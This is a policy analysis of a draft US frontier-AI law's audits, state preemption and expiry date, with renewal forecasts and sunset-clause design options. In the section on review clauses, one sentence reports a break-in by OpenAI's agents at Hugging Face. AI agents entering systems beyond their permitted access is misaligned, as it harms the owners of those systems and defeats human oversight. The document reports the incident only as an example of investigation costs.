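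Many safety groups object to how broad the preemption is, not to a federal standard itself. Bullock thinks an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the draft, or at least stop opposing it, if it displaced only the three frontier laws and similar ones. The FRONTIER Act moved in that direction, and Nat Purser, US policy director at AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. A narrower limit on the states would therefore make renewal easier for safety groups to accept, though it would give developers less.

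State officials would have mixed interests in a lapse. Under the draft, state attorneys general could receive the confidential audit results and help enforce the federal duties. They would lose both powers if the rule lapsed, but could enforce their own states' laws again. Most attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois would probably welcome that exchange. In a state with no frontier law, the attorney general would lose both powers and have no state law to enforce in their place.

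Joint expiry could also fail because Congress can renew either half without the other. Developers would probably ask at first for preemption alone, and safety groups for duties alone. Neither proposal could easily pass without the other side's votes, but the two sides could argue for months over which half to renew and run out of time. Texas nearly lost its plumbing law in a similar dispute over who should run the licensing system.

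### What the government could still do after a lapse

Export controls would be the government's strongest remaining power over frontier models, but they cannot require a developer to publish a safety plan, report an incident or admit an auditor. Bullock describes the June 2026 directive against Anthropic as heavy-handed, based on powers not designed for frontier AI, and potentially open to legal challenge.

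The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 would cover more of what the audits cover, but only for companies that choose to take part. It set up a framework for giving the government access to new models before release. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These arrangements do not depend on the draft, so they could outlast it. But a later president could revoke the order, a company could leave, and CAISI would need money and a legal basis for its work once its own statute had expired.

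These powers would probably make a lapse slightly more likely. A president who could still test new models and block a dangerous one would have less reason to press Congress for a renewal, much as the continuing court approval made it easier to let Section 702 expire. But if a president used export controls against several companies in 2028 or 2029, those companies might lobby for the audits because they are more predictable. The Cato Institute, which usually opposes regulation, argues that rules known in advance are better for innovation than ad hoc decisions by officials.

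The president could also weaken the state laws that would return. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funding to states with "onerous" laws. If a president elected in 2028 continued that policy, developers would have less need for preemption and so less reason to accept audits in return. They would have more reason to accept audits under a president who supported state regulation.

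### A serious incident or three quiet years

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 hints at how an alarming event would affect the vote count. CSIS reports that the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human direction. Trump's chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, then said the White House was studying an order to ensure that future models with major security implications were "proven safe" before release. Trahan wrote that the announcement had persuaded her to support a federal bill that preempted state laws. Obernolte had spent months trying to get a Democrat to support such a bill.

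The order that Trump signed in June was only voluntary, and by December Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law. Industry warnings in September led members of both parties to express concern, but neither party united around a bill. An alarming demonstration can evidently persuade individual officials within weeks without persuading 60 senators.

An incident that killed people or shut down essential services would have a larger effect, especially in the year before expiry. Few senators would want to be responsible for ending safety audits just after a disaster. A simple renewal might still have trouble passing, because supporters would want much stronger rules and critics could argue that the audits had failed to prevent the incident. Congress would most likely pass a short extension while it negotiated a replacement. If the incident involved a company that had just passed its audit,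 Congress might end the licensing system itself.

Three quiet years would weaken both sides' reasons to renew. Critics would call the audits an unnecessary expense, and supporters would struggle to prove that the audits had prevented anything. State legislatures would also be under less pressure to pass strict laws, so developers would have less need for preemption. The rule could lapse without organized opposition, because congressional leaders could give the time to other bills. Congress has left the chemical security programme lapsed in much the same way.

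Fast progress in AI could make the rules look outdated even without an incident. The draft's computing threshold would be at least three years old at renewal. Bullock worries that passing the draft could lock in a 2026 framework that doesn't suit later models. Supporters might then think a simple renewal hardly worth fighting for, as some gun-control groups did in 2004.

### Estimates for 2030

The percentages below are the author's judgement, not frequencies from past laws. The first four rows give the chance that each decision-maker would accept some form of renewal, as a separate bill or within a larger one. In the last column, renewal means continuing both the duties and preemption, perhaps in a weaker form.

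| | Only duties expire | Only preemption expires | Both expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| House leaders and a House majority | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| Senate leaders and the committee | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| Sixty senators | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| President | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| All four, if they decide independently | 24% | 21% | 43% |
| All four, if their views overlap as much as possible | 50% | 50% | 70% |
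| Midpoint of the two rows above | 37% | 35% | 57% |
| Chance of renewal, allowing for a 10% risk of running out of time | 33% | 32% | 51% |
| **Chance of lapse** | **67%** | **68%** | **49%** |
| Plausible range for lapse | 55–75% | 55–80% | 35–65% |

The midpoint reflects party ties, which make the four decisions partly dependent on one another. A rule counts as lapsed if it is not in force the day after its expiry date, even if Congress restores it months later. A short extension counts as renewal.

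If the duties and preemption expire together, the Senate estimate is 20 points higher than if only the duties expire, because Republicans who would not vote for audits alone might accept them in exchange for preemption. The estimate is no higher than 70 percent because some Democrats might prefer to let the state laws return. The presidential estimates are little more than guesses, because voters have not yet chosen the president who would decide.

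Permanent duties would face about a 5 percent risk of repeal by July 2030, since opponents would need the same four consents to remove them and would have only three years to get them. The expiry date therefore adds about 44 percentage points to the risk under joint expiry, and about 62 if the duties expire alone. Lapse is clearly more likely than renewal only if the duties expire alone.

Several developments before 2030 would change the joint-expiry estimate of 49 percent:

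- If the Senate let a simple majority end debate on bills, the 60-vote requirement would disappear. Giving a Senate majority the same 85 percent chance as its leaders lowers the risk of lapse to 38 percent.
- If the draft expired in December, alongside a defence bill, the chance of getting 60 votes might rise to 80 percent and the risk of running out of time might fall to 3 percent. Lapse would then have a 37 percent chance.
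- A serious incident in the year before expiry could raise the Senate figure to 85 percent and the other three to 95, with little risk of running out of time. The chance of lapse would fall to about 23 percent.
- After three quiet years, the Senate figure might be 60 percent and the others 80, with a 15 percent risk of running out of time. The chance of lapse would rise to about 61 percent.

What state legislatures did in 2028 and 2029 would be the best early sign of whether developers would lobby for renewal. If California or New York passed a strict law timed to take effect when preemption ended, developers would probably start lobbying well before the deadline. If neither did, developers might decide that they could accept existing state laws, and the forecast chance of lapse under joint expiry would move towards the 67 percent estimated for duties that expire alone.

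## Whether to accept an expiry date and how to draft one

Supporters of an AI rule should accept an expiry date only if it wins votes they need and can't get with a smaller concession. The date makes the rule less likely to survive but may make it more likely to pass. Feinstein made that trade in 1993, and her ban then passed the House by two votes.

### Whether expiry dates help bills pass

Bills with time limits become law more often than permanent ones. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) studied 1,025 randomly selected bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009). About 31 percent had some kind of time limit, and 13 percent of those passed, compared with 5 percent of the permanent bills.

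That gap doesn't show how much the dates helped. Sponsors may add a date because a bill is in trouble, which would hide some of the benefit. Routine bills that would pass anyway may also tend to have dates, which would exaggerate it. Fagan and Bilgel therefore looked for something that affects whether a legislator adds a date but doesn't otherwise affect whether the bill passes, and chose the legislator's number of children. They estimated that a sunset clause has an average effect of 60 percent. If that is a relative increase, as Underhill and Ayres read it in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (2022), a clause would raise a 5 percent chance of passing to 8 percent. For bills that already had a sunset clause, the estimate was only about 20 percent.

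The method is open to doubt because legislators with more children may differ from others in age, religion or party, and any of these could affect how many of their bills pass. The sample also covers only one Congress. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a longer study that also uses 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress, finds only "qualified support" for its theory of why temporary laws meet less opposition.

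Underhill and Ayres tested whether a sunset clause changes people's opinion of a bill. In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 US adults online and gave each one description of a proposed law on drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The proposal was liberal, neutral or conservative. It was also either permanent, due to expire in five years unless Congress renewed it, or due to expire in five years unless the health department certified that it had worked. Participants rated their support from 1 to 7.

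Neither kind of clause raised support overall, but both raised it among liberals reading conservative proposals. Their average support rose from 2.70 to 3.25 with an ordinary clause and to 3.33 with the certification clause. Both figures are below the midpoint of the scale, so these liberals still opposed the proposals on average, though less strongly. Conservatives reading liberal proposals averaged 3.92 without a clause, 3.74 with an ordinary one and 3.84 with certification, and these differences were too small to mean anything.

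The experiment was too small to measure effects within each political group reliably, and Underhill and Ayres did not correct for running many tests. Both topics had fairly liberal aims. The participants were not legislators, who know more about how bills fail. A senator who expects to be able to block a renewal benefits from an expiry date, whatever the public thinks of it.

Even so, the result should concern supporters of an AI rule, because they would need Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster in 2027. If those senators see the rule as liberal regulation, an expiry date may win over few of them. Supporters would be safer offering one only when a particular senator promises a vote in return.

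Supporters could instead accept a weaker rule with no expiry date. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. A weaker permanent rule might do more good than a strong one that lasts three years, and a later legislature could strengthen it. But a rule that only requires what companies already do may not be worth having.

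### Comparing expected years in force

Suppose a permanent AI bill has a 10 percent chance of passing. If it passes, it has a 5 percent chance of repeal over the next ten years, on average about halfway through. A bill that passes would therefore be in force for an expected 9.75 of those ten years. Multiplying by the 10 percent chance of passage gives an expected 0.98 years in force.

Suppose that a three-year expiry date raises the chance of passing from 10 to 16 percent, and that the rule then has an even chance of being renewed for the rest of the decade. If it passes, it will be in force on average for three years plus half of the remaining seven, or 6.5 years. Multiplying by the 16 percent chance of passing gives 1.04 expected years in force, slightly more than under the permanent bill.

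| Bill | Chance of passing | Expected years in force if it passes | Expected years overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 10% | 9.75 | 0.98 |
| Three-year term, even chance of a lasting renewal | 16% | 6.5 | 1.04 |
| Three-year term, one-in-three chance of a lasting renewal | 16% | 5.3 | 0.85 |
| Three-year term, even chance of renewal every three years | 16% | 5.4 | 0.86 |
| Seven-year term, even chance of a lasting renewal | 16% | 8.5 | 1.36 |

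In the second row, the sunset clause is worth accepting only if it makes the bill at least 1.5 times as likely to pass. A 60 percent increase in the chance of passage is just enough, while a 20 percent increase is far too small. If the chance of renewal is one in three, as estimated earlier for AI duties that expire alone, the clause must make the bill more than 1.8 times as likely to pass.

These sums give every year equal weight. If the next three years of AI development matter twice as much as later ones, the clause is worth accepting even if it makes the bill only about 1.34 times as likely to pass. The sums are also based on Congress getting only one chance to pass a bill. If the permanent version could return in a year or two with better prospects, passing a temporary rule now might remove the pressure to pass it.

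### Arguments for expiry in a fast-moving field

A rule about a new technology may depend on facts that soon change. Some state AI bills apply their stricter requirements only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that many more models than legislators intended have already passed such thresholds or soon will, and that computing power may be a poor guide to risk. Once a statute is in force, companies build their compliance around it and some people come to depend on it, so even a bad statute tends to stay. An expiry date would force supporters to show that a duty such as an audit reduces risk.

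In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier gives an example from trucking. US rules require the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning triangles a short distance away, but a driverless truck has nobody on board to set them out. Regulators have not yet approved a proposal to use warning lights instead.

The legal scholar Ranchordás (2015) recommends temporary laws when regulators can't make informed predictions about a new product. *The Innovation State* (2015), also by Ranchordás, suggests sunset clauses for disruptive innovations, which can quickly make a rule obsolete, and "sunrise clauses", which delay a rule's start, for technologies that haven't reached the market yet. One of Ranchordás's examples is the Segway, an electric scooter that Dutch officials and insurers debated for almost six years because it fitted no existing category of vehicle. A sunset clause would have helped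 little there, because no legislature would let its traffic laws lapse to allow a scooter on the road.

Regular renewal might also stop officials from stretching old laws. Adler and Walker argue that when Congress fails to update statutes, agencies use them for purposes the enacting Congress never considered. The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 may be an example. But Adler and Walker accept that the drawbacks of compulsory renewal may outweigh the benefits for some regulatory laws.

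Legislators may know more later. The International Center for Law & Economics, which wants AI regulations to include both sunset clauses and compulsory reviews, stresses the value of waiting for information. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* argues that an approaching expiry date can also draw information out of companies, because those that want a law extended have a reason to tell legislators how it works.

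### Arguments against it

An expiry date can weaken a rule while it is still in force. Frazier, who favours sunset clauses, warns that companies may not know how far to change their operations for a law that may not last. Underhill and Ayres cite a similar complaint that temporary tax credits for renewable energy discouraged the long-term investments they were supposed to encourage. Auditors licensed under the June 2026 draft would face the same uncertainty.

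Government staff may also leave as the date approaches, and the agency can't quickly replace them. Opponents have less reason to negotiate improvements if they can wait for the whole rule to expire, as the NRA could after 1996.

Expiry dates are also a crude way to correct outdated rules. Legislators must predict, years ahead, when a rule will need attention. If a computing threshold becomes obsolete after one year, a three-year clause leaves it in place for two more, then puts the rest of the law at risk to fix it. Dickinson and Frazier themselves doubt that legislators will fund evaluators and revisit their choices. They would rather rely mainly on court-made law, such as the rules on negligence and defective products. But lawsuits usually follow an injury, so they are a weak substitute for checks meant to prevent a catastrophe.

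The case for expiry is strongest for details that depend on current technology, such as thresholds and test methods, and weakest for the people and institutions that a government needs however the technology develops. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to act later. On that view, the June draft should not have made CAISI, the government's AI testing office, expire along with the duties on companies. A permanent testing office would make it easier to judge whether to renew the duties and to restore them if they lapsed.

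### Choosing the length and the date

A longer term is the simplest improvement, as the last row of the table shows. The 1994 ban and the 2015 cyber information-sharing law both had ten-year terms. For frontier AI, a seven-year term would give Congress several years of audits to study instead of three rounds. Drafters could also start the clock when the duties begin rather than when the president signs the bill, because agencies often run late. According to Frazier, California's privacy regulator quickly fell behind its rulemaking deadlines, and a court delayed the rules as a result. If that happened under a three-year AI law, the duties might expire before anyone had learned much from them.

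A long term before expiry can't protect a rule from a change in political control. The ban's supporters lost the House within two months of its enactment and had not won it back by the time the ban expired in 2004. Sceptics may also refuse a long term, since the expiry date is a concession meant to give them another vote soon.

The ban expired seven weeks before a presidential election, when House leaders had good reason to spare their members a vote. Congress left a longer gap in the 2017 tax law, setting 23 sections that lowered individual income taxes to expire in December 2025, 11 months before the next congressional elections. A date far from an election doesn't guarantee renewal, though. The chemical security programme lapsed when no must-pass bill was due, even though the next congressional elections were more than 15 months away.

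An expiry date in the weeks just after an election can also work. Kysar notes that Congress renewed important expiring tax cuts at the end of 2010. For an AI rule, the best choice is probably December of an odd-numbered year, when Congress usually finishes the annual defence bill and the next election is almost a year away. A September 30 date would coincide with a funding bill, but the information-sharing law lapsed on that date in 2025 when the funding bill failed.

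### Guaranteeing a vote

A law can provide for a vote on its own renewal. The closest precedent is the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress cancel a recent agency regulation by a simple majority in each chamber, with the president's approval. Opponents can't filibuster the measure in the Senate. Adler and Walker report that Congress used the act to cancel 14 major regulations from the end of the Obama administration. A renewal procedure modeled on the act would limit debate, forbid amendments and set a deadline for the vote.

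Copying that act exactly would not have saved the assault weapons ban, because its fast procedure applies only in the Senate and the ban's renewal died in the House. A guaranteed vote in both chambers would have stopped House leaders from keeping the extension off the schedule and senators from filibustering it. With 52 senators already in favour, the extension would then have depended on an uncertain House vote.

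The main weakness of a guaranteed vote is that the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules. A House majority could switch off the procedure before the expiry date, although its members would have to vote openly to do so. A ban on amendments would also stop Congress from updating an AI rule when renewing it. To allow updates, drafters could let the responsible committee propose one revised version, with the unchanged rule going to a vote if the committee proposed nothing.

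### Letting an official extend the rule

Congress could let the rule continue if an official certifies that it has met a stated condition. Underhill and Ayres distinguish two versions. In one, certification only permits Congress to renew the law, so supporters still need to pass a new statute. In the other, certification keeps the law in force unless Congress repeals it. The second protects a rule far better because opponents would have to pass a bill to end it. Participants in the experiment supported laws with a certification clause about as much as laws with an ordinary sunset clause, so adding this protection might not lose many votes.

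Congress has made legal changes depend on an executive finding before. Its 2010 law ending the ban on openly gay people serving in the military made the change conditional on a Defense Department review. However, that law used a finding to end an old policy, not to keep a new one. Israel's temporary provision on security guards' guns, which a minister kept extending, is a closer example. It also illustrates the danger that an official may keep extending a temporary law with little scrutiny. The opposite danger is that a president who dislikes the rule can end it by doing nothing.

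Much depends on what the official has to certify. If the assault weapons ban had needed a study proving it effective in order to continue, it would have ended on the evidence available in 2004. The version reported in 1993 would have ended the ban only if a study proved it ineffective, so under that version the ban would probably have survived.

No study could show within a few years that audits had prevented an AI catastrophe, because catastrophes are rare with or without audits. A better test would be something an official can observe, such as whether enough licensed auditors are operating and whether developers have fixed problems that the audits found.

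### Adding time after the expiry date

A continuation period keeps all or part of a law in force for a while after its expiry date. Colorado's one-year wind-up period for agencies also gives legislators another session to change their minds. An AI rule could use such a period to keep audit records confidential, preserve auditors' legal protections and let them finish work in progress.

Extra time can also remove the pressure to act, as it probably did with Section 702. The statute could limit this risk by continuing the duties only if at least one chamber had already passed a renewal. This would give Congress time to finish a renewal without extending the duties when it had done nothing.

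Drafters can also do the opposite and make the result of inaction unpleasant. Adler and Walker mention "hammer" provisions, designed to push Congress into legislating. The 1938 farm law behind the Farm Bill has a similar effect. For AI, the fallback might be a strict licensing rule that neither developers nor most members of Congress wanted. But Congress sometimes misses deadlines even when nearly everyone wants to meet them, and the country would then have to live with the bad rule.

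### Tying rival groups together

If two groups want different parts of a law and both parts expire on the same date, each group needs the other's votes to renew the law. The Farm Bill combines support for farmers, which rural members want, with food aid, which matters more to many urban members. For AI, pairing preemption with the federal duties lowers the estimated risk of the duties lapsing from 67 percent to 49 percent.

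A later Congress can undo the pairing. In 2013 the House passed the farm programmes and food aid as separate bills, although the final 2014 law reunited them. Replacing the June 2026 draft's separate expiry clauses with a single clause covering every part would make it harder to renew one part and overlook another, but a determined majority could still split them.

When they published the draft, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper. But bipartisan support when a law passes doesn't guarantee bipartisan support when it expires. Drafters should check that each party would still lose something if the law ended on its expiry date.

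### Reviewing the rule without ending it

Supporters who want a rule to stay current can require reviews instead of an expiry date. California did this in SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising independent verification organizations. The agency must review the criteria regularly and revise them as technology and professional standards change. No company has to hire one of these organizations, and the California Senate describes the framework as voluntary.

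Critics doubt that this will keep the law current. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, argues that laws like SB 813 become outdated almost immediately. One difficulty is the cost of investigations. Albergotti reports that investigating a single incident, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, took the equivalent of $400,000 in AI computation, which OpenAI paid for. A review clause is of little use if the reviewers can't afford to investigate.

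Officials can also review rules and change little. Frazier recounts that nine federal agencies examined more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 but made very few changes. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90 percent of the time. That figure includes clarifications, so it doesn't mean that 90 percent of the rules were bad. But the contrast suggests that a review's value depends heavily on who is in office.

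The European Union has had similar trouble. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* assesses eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria for adaptability. It finds that the laws contain many review clauses and monitoring duties but provide little capacity to act on the results.

A better review clause would name an outside reviewer, set a date and require a published response. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes some of this. GAO would report every year on whether there are enough licensed auditors and how independent they are, and would recommend changes. Nobody would have to adopt the recommendations, but the audits would continue while Congress considered them.

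### Putting dates on orders instead of the law

Some sceptics mainly fear that officials will misuse a particular power, such as the power to block a model. Congress can address that fear by making each use of the power expire while the law stays in force. For example, a president can declare a national emergency under a permanent statute, but the emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The FRONTIER Act would set much shorter time limits on emergency orders against AI developers and bar a second provisional order based on the same facts.

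Renewal can become routine here too, as it did during the 17 years when export controls rested on emergency powers. Routine renewal would be harder if each renewal required new evidence and the company could challenge it in court.

For supporters of audits, this is one of the smallest concessions available. A developer that fears an arbitrary shutdown gets a time limit on every order, while the duty to undergo audits never comes up for renewal. The concession won't satisfy a company whose real objection is to the audits.
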